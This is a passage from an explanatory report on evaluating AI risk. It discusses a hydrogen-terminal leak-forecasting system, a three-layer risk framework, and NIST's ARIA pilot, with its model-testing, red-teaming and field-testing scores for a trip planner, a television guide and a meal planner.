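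The published tests of the hydrogen system belong to the capability layer. When the system had to estimate the size of the leak itself, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 2.5 percentage points. That error is large relative to the 4 per cent limit, but many of the readings were well above the limit, where a small error would not change what the operator should do. A study of human interaction would show operators the forecasts and record what they did. Systemic effects might appear only after many ports had bought the system. Ports might cut control-room staff because they relied on the AI for monitoring, or they might all be exposed to its weakness with large leaks.

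La Malfa's team divides the human layer further, which helps an analyst consider more than the person at the screen. AI-generated targets can change how managers treat their staff. Clinical staff may feel pressure to follow an automated triage score against their own judgement, and responsibility can be spread so widely that a worker cannot find anyone to object to. At the hydrogen terminal, the pressure might come from a manager who compares how often each operator delays a ship.

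The team used the three layers to prompt a language model, which wrote thousands of risk scenarios. The team then sorted these into categories, together with 233 real incidents and documented failures. Excluding ties, workers preferred the resulting list to a recent list of generative AI risks in 64 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that the categories are convenient, but it is not evidence that they help prevent accidents. An evaluator can use the three layers to decide where to look, but they do not specify how to measure what is there or how to weigh a good result in one layer against a bad result in another.

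### Testing AI with ordinary users

NIST has tried to turn a similar idea into a test through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The programme is still active, and NIST published a planning manual for such evaluations on 18 September 2026. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips.

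ARIA tests each application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then answer questions, such as whether they trust it and how likely they are to cook the meal it suggested. Trained annotators also assess the conversations. The full report, NIST (2025), gives example risk scores out of ten, where a higher score is worse:

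| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. The television guide looked fairly safe in model testing but did worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did worst in model testing. Testing with fixed prompts alone would have given a misleading picture of both.

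Part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the users. The meal planner's fixed prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have made. To isolate the effect of the users, NIST would need to compare conversations on the same requests.

The field-testing scores also combine the annotators' assessments with the users' own impressions. Annotators scored the meal planner worse than users did (3.56 versus 2.03), and the trip planner showed a similar gap, but users gave the television guide the worse score. Users of the two planners may have overlooked problems that trained annotators noticed, which is the kind of mistake that testing a model alone cannot reveal. The gap is only weak evidence of this, because the two groups answered different questions.

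Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient". ARIA does calculate an overall score, but readers can trace it back to each level and each question. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result with fixed prompts cannot hide a bad one with users. An STA of 1.2 could hide a bad result if assessors simply averaged its three parts.

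Unlike control-room staff, the pilot's users were not responsible for anyone's safety, had no managers, shifts or written procedures, and said what they would do instead of doing it. NIST does not intend ARIA as a certification scheme. In August 2026 the agency published a draft of a more flexible method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which organisations can use to design tests around their own goals. It accepted comments on the draft until October.

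A hydrogen terminal could combine the idea of field testing with the older methods. It could use STPA to find situations in which an operator might ignore a correct forecast, then recreate them in a simulator. Suppose 50 operators each face one such forecast and five dismiss it. The best estimate of the dismissal rate is 10 per cent, but with so few operators the true rate could plausibly be about 3 to 22 per cent. Putting those limits into the event tree, with hesitation still at 20 per cent, gives between 2.2 and 3.9 uncontrolled leaks per 1,000. The terminal would still need to check the estimate against its own records once the system was in use, since people may behave differently in a drill.
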